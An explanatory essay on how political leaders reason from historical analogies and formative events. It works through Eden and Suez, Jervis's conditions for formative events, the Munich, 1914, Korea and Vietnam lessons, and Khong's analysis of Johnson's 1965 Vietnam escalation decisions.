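# How leaders reason from past events: historical analogies and formative crises in political judgment

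## What does it mean to reason from a past event?

A historical analogy is an inference that two events alike in one respect will also be alike in another. Political leaders often draw such inferences, especially in crises, from a short list of events, most of them wars. Historians and political scientists have studied this habit closely since the 1970s. Later work builds mainly on Ernest May's *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), *Thinking in Time* (1986) by May and Richard Neustadt, and Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992). Levy's *Learning and foreign policy* (1994) reviewed this literature and concluded that inferences from experience often affect policy far more than ordinary rules of evidence would justify.

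The British attack on Egypt in 1956 is a standard example. On 26 July Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president, nationalised the Anglo-French company that ran the Suez Canal. A week later Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that the canal carried about half of Western Europe's oil (Hansard, 1956). By then comparisons with the 1930s had already begun. Lucas's *Divided We Stand* traces them through the diplomatic cables. The day after the nationalisation, the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, likened it to Hitler's seizure of the Rhineland, the border region that German troops had entered unopposed in March 1936, in breach of treaty. Selwyn Lloyd, Eden's foreign secretary, told the Americans that Nasser had the same type of mind as Hitler. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, told them that nobody wanted another Munich, meaning the conference of September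 1938 at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

Eden shifted between comparing Nasser to Mussolini and to Hitler. "I have never thought Nasser a Hitler," he wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower on 5 August, in a letter that Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis* reprints. He thought Mussolini was the closer parallel. A month later he sent Eisenhower a letter that began with Hitler's "carefully planned movements" in the 1930s and presented the canal seizure as the start of a similar campaign that would leave Western Europe at Nasser's mercy for its oil. Ivone Kirkpatrick, the senior official at the Foreign Office, who had served in the Berlin embassy in the 1930s, had drafted this letter. By early October Eden had returned to the Mussolini comparison, writing in *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower* that Nasser was now in Russian hands just as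 Mussolini had been in Hitler's.

### The form of the inference

Whichever dictator Eden chose, the argument had the same shape:

- Event A had features X and Y. (In the 1930s a dictator broke an agreement by a sudden seizure, X. When nobody stopped him he went on to seize more, until it took a world war to defeat him, Y.)
- Event B has feature X. (In 1956 Nasser broke an agreement by a sudden seizure.)
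- So event B will have feature Y. (If nobody stops Nasser, he will go on to seize more.)

The first line is a historical claim, and it is accurate for Hitler. The second was less certain than Eden's speeches suggested. His own Cabinet noted on 27 July, in minutes that Spartacus Educational also reproduces, that in narrow legal terms Nasser had only bought out the shareholders of an Egyptian company. The third line is the most doubtful. It can be false even if the first two are true, because the argument assumes without saying so that X brings Y with it, or at least that whatever produced Y in the first case is also present in the second. After the Rhineland, Hitler had a large industrial economy, a rapidly growing army and a programme of conquest. Egypt had nothing comparable, and Eden recognised part of this difference in August, when he rejected the Hitler comparison because Nasser had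 "no warlike people behind him".

The evidence about Y that did not depend on the 1930s was thin. Lucas found only one report of Egyptian subversion in the British records, about an organisation in Libya that planned to sabotage British equipment and attack British troops. British officials in Libya thought its purpose was to stop Britain from invading Egypt from there. The UK government history blog's *What's the Context?* (2016) argues that Nasser had more immediate aims, namely revenue, a show of defiance towards the West, and a stronger position against opponents at home. It also argues that the Americans underestimated his ambition to lead the Arab world. Nasser could be ambitious and hostile without being able to do what Hitler did, so the case against the analogy does not depend on his being harmless.

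People who forecast from a past event usually also infer a remedy from it. Those who invoke the Rhineland or Munich mean that force should have come early, when less of it would have been needed. They assume that an Anglo-French stand in 1936 or 1938, which never happened, would have worked, and that the same remedy would work in a different country and decade. Two of Eden's contemporaries accepted much of the likeness but rejected the remedy. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the Labour opposition, told the Commons on 2 August that Nasser's conduct was "all very familiar" from Mussolini and Hitler. In the same speech, according to Hansard, he said it would be hard to find any legal justification for force in what Nasser had done to the canal, and warned against letting the United Nations brand Britain an aggressor. Eisenhower likewise accepted Eden's estimate of Nasser's intentions in a September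 letter, quoted in History Learning's *Dwight Eisenhower and Suez*, but he expected an attack to rally the Arab world to Nasser. He preferred slow economic and political pressure, since "Nasser thrives on drama".

What the 1930s added to Eden's thinking, I would guess most readers of these letters will agree, was urgency.

To anyone who believed that waiting had been the mistake in 1938, every week of negotiation in 1956 looked like the same mistake. Eisenhower noticed this, and Lucas reports that he told his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that a further letter might only be useful for breaking Eden's "apparent fixation" that delay would bring catastrophe. Eden was also under other pressures not to wait, including newspapers that called him weak and an intelligence service that insisted Nasser was a Soviet puppet. Khong set out in his book to answer whether analogies shape such decisions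 or only justify them.

Acting on the comparison did Britain serious harm. Under a secret agreement with Britain and France, Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October. British and French aircraft began bombing two days later, and their troops landed on 5 and 6 November. American pressure forced a ceasefire almost at once, when the allies held a third of the Canal Zone and Nasser was still in power. Macmillan told the Cabinet that Britain had lost £100 million of its reserves in the first week of November. The true figure was £31.7 million, according to the biographer D. R. Thorpe, cited by Spartacus Educational, but the run on sterling was real. *Northwest of Suez* (Boughton, 2000) describes a financial crisis alongside the political one, in which all four combatants sought and got help from the International Monetary Fund. Nasser blocked the canal that the operation was meant to secure, and several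 European countries had to ration petrol. British troops left in December, Eden resigned in January 1957, and the United States replaced Britain as the leading Western power in the region. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, drew his own conclusions from the retreat.

### Lessons and learning

An analogy connects two particular events. A lesson is the general rule a person takes from a past event, whether or not the event supports it. "Nasser is another Mussolini" is an analogy, and "appeasement invites further aggression" is a lesson. A person can take several lessons from the same event. Margaret Thatcher later wrote that she drew four from the Suez crisis, including that British actions should accord with international law and that he who hesitates is lost. In the summer of 1956, those two lessons would have supported different courses of action.

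A formative event has a lasting effect on how a person or a generation judges later events. For Eden the obvious candidate is the appeasement of the dictators, in which he took part. According to Time's *Great Britain*, he became the youngest foreign secretary in a century at 38, and Mussolini complained that London had sent a little boy to deal with him. Eden was in office when German troops entered the Rhineland. In 1938 he resigned from Neville Chamberlain's government, declaring that he did not believe in appeasement.

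Overlearning means changing one's beliefs more, or applying a lesson more widely, than the event warrants. Gilmour (1960), a journalist and later Conservative minister, accused Eden of this in *Half Circle*, arguing that the politicians of 1956 were so afraid of repeating the old mistake that they failed to notice what was new. Underlearning means changing one's beliefs less than the event warrants. Eden arguably did this in the same months about the Americans. Eisenhower wrote on 3 September that American opinion flatly rejected the use of force, but Eden went on insisting that Washington favoured his moves, a misreading for which Lucas can find no excuse.

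Both terms depend on a judgement about what an event warrants, which is often disputed. Levy avoids this problem by defining learning as a change of belief, or of confidence in a belief, that follows from observing and interpreting experience. The new belief need not be truer than the old one. A leader who draws a false conclusion from a war has still learned, even if the change is for the worse. Levy defines learning this way because he wants to explain why policies change, and incorrect learning is an important cause of such changes.

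Levy also warns that a change of policy does not prove a change of belief. Governments reverse course because an ally threatens them, money runs out or an election brings in different people. During the Suez crisis, for example, Britain reversed its policy within days in November 1956, yet Eden told the Commons in December that he would make the same decisions again. Officials may also change their minds but lack the power to change policy. Anyone who wants to show that a leader learned from an event therefore needs evidence, beyond the policy record, of what the leader believed before and after it.

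### Munich, 1914, Korea and Vietnam

Four events come up so often in this literature that their names work as shorthand.

"Munich" stands for the rule that concessions to an aggressor bring more aggression. Besides Eden, Levy names four American presidents who invoked it: Harry Truman over Korea, John F. Kennedy over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam, and George Bush during the Gulf War of 1991. *History, Learning, and International Relations*, an E-International Relations essay on how such rules take hold, objects that the Munich rule offers only a choice between appeasement and resistance, when the two can work together.

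"1914" usually stands for a great war that governments stumble into through miscalculation and rigid military plans, but it has had other uses. In the Suez debate, the Liberal leader Clement Davies recalled that Britain had gone to war in August 1914 to uphold a treaty, and concluded that it must now respect international law.

"Korea" refers to the war of 1950 to 1953, in which American forces defended South Korea and ended up fighting China to a stalemate. General Matthew Ridgway and others concluded from the war that the United States should stay out of land wars in Asia. Others concluded that intervention could hold back a communist attack.

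The main lesson associated with "Vietnam" is to avoid long wars with no clear way to win. Others argue that the war was winnable and that the mistake was to fight it under political restrictions. E-International Relations treats this second reading as reasoning in reverse, in which people who already wanted a policy rewrote the history to suit it.

A lesson can also help when the history behind it is wrong. Shortly before the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy read *The Guns of August*, in which Barbara Tuchman argued that Europe's leaders took the risks of 1914 because they did not foresee how long and destructive the war would be and did not know their own military plans. Historians have since rejected that account, according to E-International Relations, but the book was arguably one reason for Kennedy's caution.

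The Cuban missile crisis took place in October 1962. Khrushchev had been secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba since the summer. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the 16th. He convened a group of advisers, known as ExComm, who spent most of a week secretly weighing an air strike, an invasion and a blockade. On 22 October he revealed the missiles on television and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. It took effect on the 24th, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On the 26th Khrushchev privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On the 27th he publicly demanded that the United States also withdraw its nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day, a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening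 Kennedy's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, offered the no-invasion pledge and secretly promised to remove the Jupiters. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on 28 October.

### Why leaders turn to the past

Comparing a crisis with a known event is quick because it supplies a description of the problem, a forecast and a course of action all at once, while a fresh analysis would have to work out each of them. This speed matters because leaders often have little time. Kennedy's advisers had about six days before the Cuban missile crisis became public, which is a long time for such a crisis. Eden ordered his military chiefs to prepare a plan the morning after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal.

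Leaders also have few cases to go on. An insurer can count thousands of house fires, but Eden did not have enough past canal seizures to work out what usually follows one. The closest precedent was probably Iran, which had nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951. Britain and the United States backed the coup that overthrew its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq, in 1953. *What's the Context?* notes that some in Britain did think of Mossadeq, and that the comparison misled them too, because they assumed the Americans would again want the leader gone.

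Leaders also work from ambiguous information. Nasser's speeches could be read as a programme or as theatre, and British intelligence in the region was short of resources. Edward Heath, then the government's chief whip, watched Eden go through the reports in the summer and autumn of 1956 and thought that at times "he seemed to read into them what he wanted". A remembered case is useful because it helps leaders fill gaps in what they know, but it is hard to correct because they also use it to interpret the reports that might have counted against the comparison.

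The main alternative would be to deduce policy from a general theory, as the Bolsheviks tried to do in their first years in power. But Marxism, realism and liberalism are also drawn from past events, according to E-International Relations, so a leader who distrusts analogies and relies on theory is still reasoning from history, without seeing the particular cases behind the theory.

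## Why do some events mark leaders more than others?

When North Korean troops invaded South Korea in June 1950, Harry Truman thought first of Manchuria, the Chinese region that Japan had seized in 1931. As Jervis remarked in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Truman could instead have thought of the many nineteenth-century European wars that left the United States untouched. That comparison would have been an argument for staying out of Korea.

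Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, spent much of his career studying how governments misread one another. In the 1968 article, he listed several factors unrelated to a new crisis that influence which past event a leader will think of. He reworked the list eight years later in chapter 6 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

### Seeing what one expects

Jervis began from the idea that people tend to see what they expect to see, and he took much of his evidence from experimental psychology. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed subjects playing cards very briefly, including trick cards such as a red spade or a black diamond. The subjects needed a longer look to identify the trick cards and sometimes took them for normal ones. After recognising one trick card, though, they identified others much faster. Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed ambiguous pictures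 to students of police administration, and the advanced students saw more violence in them than the beginners did. DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave business executives the same facts about a company and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. Their answers leaned heavily towards their own departments.

Jervis argued that leaders who have lived through one aggressor need less evidence to recognise another. British and French statesmen in the 1930s knew that another Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one. The people who governed after 1945 were much quicker to suspect that other leaders were aggressors.

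Being quicker to suspect a threat does not necessarily make someone a better judge of it. Jervis noted that nobody could say whether the advanced police students saw the pictures more accurately than the beginners. He also thought that career diplomats, whose work had taught them about aggressors recognised too late, might be prone to see aggression everywhere. Officials at the British Foreign Office overestimated Germany's aggressiveness before 1914. The same suspicion was right in the 1930s, when people with close professional knowledge of foreign affairs were more common among the opponents of appeasement than among its supporters. The experiments make Jervis's mechanism plausible but do not show it at work in a cabinet, because glancing at a card differs from reading diplomatic reports for a month.

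In 1968 Jervis thought that expectations usually mattered more than wishes. He suggested, for instance, that American officials misjudged the political climate in Cuba in April 1961 because they believed that Communist governments are unpopular, not because they hoped this one was. His preface to the 2017 edition of the book gave emotion and motive a larger role. In his short memoir *How I Got Here* (2020), he wrote that each actor in international politics sees the situation very differently, "usually in a self-serving manner". If so, leaders may remember a crisis in ways that flatter them, as well as selectively.

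### Jervis's four conditions

According to *Perception and Misperception*, an event most affects a leader's later judgement when they experienced it first-hand, when it came early in their adult life or career, when it had important consequences for them or their nation, and when they know few other events that might suggest a different interpretation.

**First-hand experience.** People who take part in an event give it time and effort and often risk their reputations. Jervis thought this affected both how much they learn and what they learn. An official who had worked on getting troops into South Korea would remember the Korean War differently from one who had considered using nuclear weapons in it, or one who had drafted the messages to China. An event influences a person most when it proves him right after others have called him wrong. Jervis gives the example of Eden, who resigned in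 1938 and was vindicated by later events. He was then more likely to see another Hitler in leaders he quarrelled with, including Nasser.

The same condition can produce a good forecast. Robert Coulondre, the French ambassador in Berlin in 1939, had earlier served in Moscow and was very alert to the danger of a deal between Hitler and Stalin. He warned Paris of it through the spring and summer, and Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact in August. Jervis found it hard to see any difference between how Coulondre handled the evidence and how ambassadors who were wrong handled it. He made the same point about Winston Churchill, who, like Neville Chamberlain, fitted each ambiguous piece of news about Germany into what he already believed.

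**Timing** is not on the 1968 list of conditions. The reasoning is that young adults have few settled political opinions, so an early event can easily shape their views and how they interpret later events. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1960s, Jervis joined the Free Speech Movement, a campaign for students' right to organise politically, and opposed the Vietnam War. He recalled that neither experience changed his general political views, which were "already deeply anchored", while people with much less political experience were more strongly affected. He was only in his early twenties, but he had been handing out election leaflets since he was about twelve. The important factor seems to have been political inexperience, to which age is only a rough guide.

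**Important consequences.** Norway stayed out of the First World War while favouring the Allies. The political scientist Annette Baker Fox, whom Jervis cites, found that this success made Norwegians confident they could stay out of the next war too, although the two situations differed in vital ways. Germany invaded in April 1940, and the lesson of that failure became an important factor in Norway's decision to join NATO. In both cases Norwegians learned from the largest recent event in their country's foreign relations. The event's size made it memorable, which is no reason to think it was the best available guide.

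**An event tends to mark leaders more when they know few others to compare it with.** A leader who can think of several ways a situation might develop is less likely to seize on the first comparison. Jervis suggested that citizens of countries with relatively little experience of international politics, such as the United States, may rely more on the few major events they know. He also cited Henry Kissinger's view that European statesmen were slow to recognise the threat from Napoleon because they had only dealt with rulers who wanted to adjust the existing order, not overthrow it.

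This is the only one of the four conditions that a leader can do much about, since he can always read more history. But doing so may not help as much as one might expect. Eden had a first-class degree in Persian and Arabic and had been foreign secretary three times before he became prime minister, so ignorance of other cases hardly explains his judgment of Nasser.

### How the lesson goes wrong

Jervis also criticises the quality of this learning. A review of the new edition on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, summarises his advice as paying less attention to what happened and more to why. People remember that a policy came before a success and conclude that it caused the success, a fallacy called *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this").

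Norway shows how the error develops. The government declared neutrality in 1914, and the country stayed at peace. That outcome depended on what the warring powers wanted as well as on Norway's policy, but it was natural to credit the policy. In 1940 Germany wanted Norwegian harbours for its navy and a secure route for the iron ore it shipped through Narvik. Repeating the policy could not bring back the German and British calculations of 1914. The Cove reviewer makes the general point that a decision-maker who underestimates what was outside his control will see very different situations as alike.

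People learn poorly from success because it gives them no reason to ask what else contributed to the outcome. Jervis quotes the saying that "nothing fails like success". In their E-International Relations essay, the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Zhang cite research in which people credited their successes to their own character, blamed their failures on circumstances and played down luck.

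After a failure, leaders tend to overcorrect. George Santayana wrote that those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it, but Jervis suggested that those who do remember it are condemned to make the opposite mistake. If the last policy seemed too soft, leaders conclude that the next should be hard, and few ask whether softness caused the failure.

Even people who correctly understand the causes of a past event can go wrong by applying its lesson under different conditions. French planners built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along the German border, because they believed defenders had held a decisive advantage on the Western Front in the First World War. Lebow and Zhang consider that belief good history, but it led to bad policy because by 1940 armies had learned to combine tanks, infantry and aircraft, and could bypass a strongpoint instead of storming it.

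A remembered event also changes how people interpret later evidence. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian and later German chancellor, fought three wars between 1864 and 1871 and afterwards mainly wanted to preserve what he had won. According to Jervis, most European statesmen continued to think he had aggressive plans for at least ten years. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like those he had used to prepare for war, and the statesmen interpreted them based on what they remembered of him.

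Jervis makes his argument most sharply about Munich. People who remember Hitler are more alert to the possibility that a state is an aggressor who must be met by force, and that an aggressor will announce his plans, as Hitler did in *Mein Kampf*. They also find both more readily in ambiguous evidence. Yet the chance that a given state is such an aggressor, he wrote, is no higher because Hitler once existed, and *Mein Kampf* makes later aggressors, if anything, less likely to announce their plans.

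This is right about the world but slightly too strict about what people may learn from it. Someone who thought in 1930 that no modern European government would behave as Hitler's did had good reason to think again by 1940. People overlearn when they revise their estimate too far. Judging how far to revise it requires knowing how often rulers who seized something went on to seize more, and leaders who invoked Munich did not usually know this.

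### Shared lessons and the previous generation's mistake

Jervis concluded that if events affect the young most, and a great war or depression affects nearly everybody, then people of about the same age in the same country should learn similar lessons. He also concluded that these lessons may not shape policy until decades later, since someone affected by an event at 25 may not hold high office until 50 or 60. By then the lesson may no longer fit current conditions, and many of the colleagues who might have corrected it will believe it too.

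Jervis illustrated the pattern with the two world wars, suggesting that diplomats may be prepared to avoid the previous war. Many British and French leaders of the 1930s believed that the First World War had come about largely through misunderstanding, and that patient, unthreatening diplomacy could have prevented it. They tried to conciliate Hitler partly because of this belief. Their successors concluded that conciliation had been the wrong response, which partly explains the West's attitude to Russia and China in the Cold War.

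The historian Ernest May similarly argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that officials plan against the mistake they think the previous generation made. Franklin Roosevelt's wartime planners tried to avoid the errors of the peace of 1919. Truman's officials tried to deal with Stalin as they thought earlier governments should have dealt with Hitler. In May's version, officials need not have been young when the mistake was made, since they can learn about it second-hand. A central example in the book is the Vietnam War, when some American leaders saw the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, as another Hitler. *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* (2026) recounts how that comparison made any accommodation look like another Munich.

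May thought that policymakers ordinarily use history badly because they seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing it. In a passage that Petraeus quotes in *Lessons of History and Lessons of Vietnam* (1986), May found the same eagerness to learn from history in Stanley Baldwin, Adolf Hitler, Charles de Gaulle and John F. Kennedy. That such different men shared this habit suggests that it cannot by itself explain much of what they did.

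David Petraeus, who later commanded American forces in Iraq, was an army major teaching at West Point when he wrote his article. He found that senior American officers shared three lessons from Vietnam: the public will not support a long war indefinitely, civilian leaders respond to pressures that have nothing to do with the battlefield, and military force cannot solve some problems, particularly large insurgencies. A retired general made the second point more bitterly to a class at the Army War College: "Those who ordered the meal were not there when the waiter brought the check." These officers wanted to avoid any commitment abroad that might turn into another Vietnam, rather than prepare to fight the last war again.

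But the lesson officers shared was contradictory. They believed they should hold back until they had clear objectives, public support and good prospects of success. They also believed that if the United States did intervene, it should go in early and in great strength, before the public lost patience. Petraeus saw that a government can seldom do both, because early in a crisis nobody knows whether the public will support a war or how long it will last.

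It is also unclear how much of this agreement was due to the officers' generation. They were roughly the same age, but they also belonged to one profession, had attended the same colleges and had watched the same institution suffer. Petraeus's own list implies that civilians of the same age experienced the war differently.

### Why some lessons catch on

Jervis's conditions explain what an individual takes from an event. They say less about why one lesson spreads through a country while others disappear, and this is the question that Lebow and Zhang (2024) take up. Their answer is that a lesson catches on when it meets several psychological and political needs at once, and that historical accuracy has little to do with it. They offer seven propositions:

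- Lessons about people's choices do better than explanations that rest on impersonal forces, because the next government can choose differently.
- People prefer explanations in which the virtues of the main actors produced the result.
- Accounts that make a nation look good have an advantage there. Books about the Second World War sell very well in Britain and the United States, but not in France, Italy or Germany.
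- Interpretations of history are always political, and some people put them forward to advance a project or justify a claim to power.
- The mood of the period matters. Historians who write in pessimistic times look for different causes of decline from those who write in optimistic ones.
- Lessons that call for action do better than lessons that call for restraint.
- Simple rules of the form "if this, then that" do better than rules with conditions attached.

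Munich fits nearly all of these. Identifiable people can be blamed for the choice, and the lesson reflects well on Churchill and on the countries that eventually fought, calls for action, and can be stated in one sentence. Lebow and Zhang write that "learning can be a serious impediment to learning." Once a lesson like Munich's is established in a political culture, people tend to confirm it by circular reasoning and find it hard to propose another.

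Lebow and Zhang's sixth proposition is the most doubtful, and they admit that it runs against the usual finding that people prefer to leave things as they are. "No more Vietnams" was a lesson of restraint, and by Petraeus's account it still strongly influenced the American officer corps more than ten years after the last combat troops came home. Lebow and Zhang can reply that others soon contested it with a lesson about fighting without restrictions. The essay works from lessons that succeeded, so a proper test would also need a list of lessons that people proposed and then forgot, to see whether those were really more complicated, less flattering or more cautious.

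### Objections to the theory

Jervis's examples have a similar problem. With four conditions and a long life to choose from, one can nearly always find an event that seems to explain a leader's later conduct. Eden was 41 at the time of the Munich conference, but the great event of his early adulthood was the First World War. He fought in the trenches and lost two brothers, and one could just as easily have predicted from this that he would do almost anything to avoid another war. Truman was 47 when Japan invaded Manchuria, and he was a county official in Missouri with no part in the affair. Manchuria therefore fails two of the four conditions, though it was the first thing he thought of in 1950. Jervis did not say which condition takes priority when they point to different events.

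Jervis did see the difficulty in other people's explanations. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper had argued that Chamberlain's provincial business background prevented him from understanding Hitler, whereas aristocrats such as Churchill came from families that had seen revolutionaries before. Jervis replied that another historian, Donald Lammers, had found many prominent British figures whose views did not fit this pattern, and that Churchill and Chamberlain had presumably read the same history books at school. Statistical studies can avoid the problem of relying on memorable leaders by including all leaders of a given kind.

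People who live through the same event also draw opposite lessons from it. According to Paul Kecskemeti, whom Jervis cites, supporters and critics of the Allied demand for Germany's unconditional surrender in the Second World War both argued from the end of the First. Americans remain divided over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In polling that Lebow and Zhang report, about 48 per cent thought the decision to use force was wrong and 43 per cent thought it was right. Stieb (2024), in *History Has No Lessons for You*, describes how awkward it is for a historian in military education to have to warn strategists against drawing too many lessons from the past. Jervis could answer that his conditions predict which event a leader will think of, but not what the leader will conclude from it. That is a fair defence, but it makes the theory much less useful for forecasting decisions.

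The hardest objection to answer is that leaders may choose the lesson to suit what they already believe. Jervis half conceded this in 1968, when he included on his list the degree to which an analogy fits the rest of a person's beliefs. In a footnote, he noted that many Americans in the 1920s and 1930s believed their country had been wrong to enter the First World War and also wanted to stay out of European affairs. He wrote that it is difficult to determine how far their view of the war produced their isolationism and how far isolationism influenced the histories of the war.

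Jervis's own career suggests that history can change beliefs, though not in the way his first condition would predict. He started work on the Cold War with a strong bias towards deterrence, the view that threats restrain an adversary. After studying a wide range of historical cases, he had more sympathy for the "spiral model", in which threats frighten the other side and provoke threats in return. In 1963, a student paper on past insurgencies convinced him that the United States could not win in South Vietnam without excessive sacrifice while the border with the North stayed open. Living through the war and the protests did not change his general views. He changed his mind through years of reading about other people's wars, and few heads of government have time for that.

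## Do analogies shape decisions or only justify them?

On 28 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson announced that he was sending another 50,000 American troops to South Vietnam. He told reporters that surrender there would not bring peace, because Hitler had shown at Munich that aggressors who succeed only want more. A sceptic would not accept this as evidence of how Johnson reached his decision, because Johnson had to explain the war to the public and most Americans of his age already knew the story of Munich.

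*Governing by Looking Back* (Brändström, Bynander and 't Hart, 2004) describes a "political" explanation of historical analogies, in which leaders settle on a policy for other reasons and then cite history to win support for it. In the rival "cognitive" explanation, leaders use the past to work out what is happening and what they could do about it, even if they do this badly. Both explanations predict much the same speeches, so we cannot tell from speeches alone which is correct.

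Sceptics can name plausible reasons other than analogies for the Vietnam decision. Jeffrey Record, in a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, accepts that analogies have mattered in American foreign policy, but thinks that fear of a backlash at home against a president "soft on communism" drove the decision as much as anything did. Gurtov (2010), in *From Korea to Vietnam*, argues that American global strategy and China's security concerns directly connected the two wars. If so, Johnson's officials had reason to act in Vietnam much as Truman's had in Korea, even if they never drew the analogy.

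### Khong's six tasks

The fullest reply to the sceptics came from Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist who now teaches in Singapore. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, accepts that leaders use analogies to justify policies, but argues that they also think with them. In his account an analogy helps a leader with six tasks:

1. defining the situation
2. assessing the stakes
3. suggesting a response
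4. predicting whether a response will succeed
5. judging whether it is morally right
6. warning of its dangers.

The list makes the theory easier to test. If officials reasoned from a past event, the answers they took from it should fit the option they chose and fit the rejected options less well. The sixth task is especially useful because someone who only wants to sell a war has little reason to dwell on what could go wrong, so an analogy that made officials hold back is hard to explain as an attempt to win support.

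### The choice in 1965

France lost its war in Indochina in 1954, after Vietnamese communist forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu for eight weeks and captured it. The peace settlement divided Vietnam into a communist North and a South that the United States backed. By early 1965 the South was losing to communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, whom the North supplied and increasingly reinforced.

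Johnson first had to decide whether to bomb North Vietnam. His advisers had set out three broad options the previous autumn: continue as before with occasional reprisals, bomb hard and fast, or start lightly and increase the pressure in stages. He chose the third, and sustained bombing began in March. By the end of June, according to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, he was close to a second decision, to raise American troop strength from 70,000 to over 200,000. The extract in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online* also describes a concern that the bombing and the troops together might look like preparation for invading the North.

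On 27 July Johnson described five choices to his National Security Council. He could use the heavy bombers of the Strategic Air Command to try to force the North to give in. He could withdraw. He could keep the forces at their present level and go on losing ground. He could ask Congress for a great deal of money, call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing. He chose the fifth option, which was to give his commanders the men they said they needed without taking any of those measures.

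The three analogies that Khong considers most important gave different answers when applied to these choices.

| Task | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A communist North is attacking the South | An aggressor is testing whether anyone will resist | A Western army is fighting guerrillas on their own ground |
| Stakes | Very high, because other attacks may follow | Very high, because a world war may follow | A long defeat costs more prestige than leaving |
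| Response | Send troops to defend the South | Stand firm now | Negotiate and leave |
| Chance of success | Good, since South Korea survived | Good, if action comes early | Poor, however many troops go |
| Morality | Right to help the victim of an attack | Wrong to abandon a small country | Little guidance |
| Dangers | China may enter the war | The main danger is giving in | A long war without victory |

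Both the Korea and Munich analogies ruled out withdrawal from Vietnam, but they implied different limits on how hard to fight. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces pushed deep into North Korea towards the Chinese border, and China sent in an army that drove them back. Officials who remembered Korea had reason to defend South Vietnam without threatening the North's existence. That fits what the United States did in 1965, when it bombed the North in stages in the spring and sent more troops in July without going onto a war footing.

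The Munich analogy gave Johnson no reason for restraint in Vietnam. An official who thought he was facing another Hitler should, if anything, have preferred to use heavy bombers. The analogy with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu favored withdrawal, which Johnson rejected. Khong therefore concludes that the Korean analogy explains the decisions best, because it accounts for both the intervention and its limits.

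Korea also encouraged officials to expect success, because an American government had applied the lesson of the 1930s there, fought a limited war and saved South Korea. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) describes a conversation between Clark Clifford, an adviser to Johnson, and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the third year of the full American war effort. Wheeler still expected steady losses to bring the enemy to a breaking point, but he would not estimate how long that might take when Clifford asked. The article traces the idea of a breaking point to the American experience in Korea.

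### The White House meeting of 21 July

Johnson's advisers argued over the troop request in the Cabinet Room on 21 July 1965. Jack Valenti, a presidential aide, took notes by hand, which the Office of the Historian published as *Notes of Meeting*. They are abrupt and not word for word, but they show who compared Vietnam with what.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted to send large reinforcements and call up 235,000 reservists to replace the troops who went. He and Wheeler said the 75,000 men already committed were just enough to protect bases, and that stopping there would mean losing slowly instead of quickly. When Johnson asked whether anyone disagreed, George Ball, the under secretary of state, said he did. Three weeks earlier, Ball had sent Johnson a memorandum proposing a compromise settlement. *This Day In History* quotes its opening: "The South Vietnamese are losing the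 war to the Viet Cong."

Ball brought up the French first, asking whether the Viet Cong might avoid a confrontation, as they had against France. Wheeler replied that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. Johnson told Ball to come back after lunch with an alternative.

That afternoon Ball said the United States could not win. He showed Johnson a chart comparing casualties in the Korean War with public support, which had settled at 50 per cent. He predicted that rising losses would create great pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam. He suggested making demands that the government in Saigon could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. Ball admitted that North Vietnam would then control the South.

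Johnson asked whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger for breaking the word of three presidents. Ball thought it would be worse if the mightiest power in the world failed to defeat guerrillas. Johnson also asked whether Ball was likening a withdrawal from Vietnam to a withdrawal from Korea, where two American divisions were still stationed. Bundy said, "It is not analogous," and explained that Korea had a settled situation to preserve and Vietnam did not. (The notes give only the surname here, and the brothers McGeorge and William Bundy both attended.)

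Near the end of the meeting, Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, said that staying out of Vietnam carried the greater risk of a third world war. He saw a "similarity to our indolence at Munich". He then turned to practical matters, such as the seaports that would spare American troops from fighting on the roads.

These notes fit Khong's argument poorly in one respect, because nobody in them argues for sending troops by pointing to success in Korea. Ball used Korea as a warning about public opinion, and Bundy denied that it was a guide to the effects of leaving. The discussion of limits supports Khong more strongly. Early in the meeting McNamara worried that such a large force might convince the North that the Americans meant to take it over, and McGeorge Bundy said that their public statements would make clear that they did not. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did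 not expect great casualties "unless the Chinese come in". Officials had learned about this danger in Korea, though none of them mentioned Korea while discussing it. But someone with no memory of 1950 could also have seen the danger from the length of Vietnam's border with China.

### How Khong tests his explanation

Khong draws on more than one meeting, comparing what officials said in public with what they said in private. A leader who cites Munich on television but never in the Cabinet Room is probably using it as a slogan. Brändström and colleagues adopt this comparison and explain that public use shows an analogy has a place in the political process, while private use adds evidence that officials were using it to reason.

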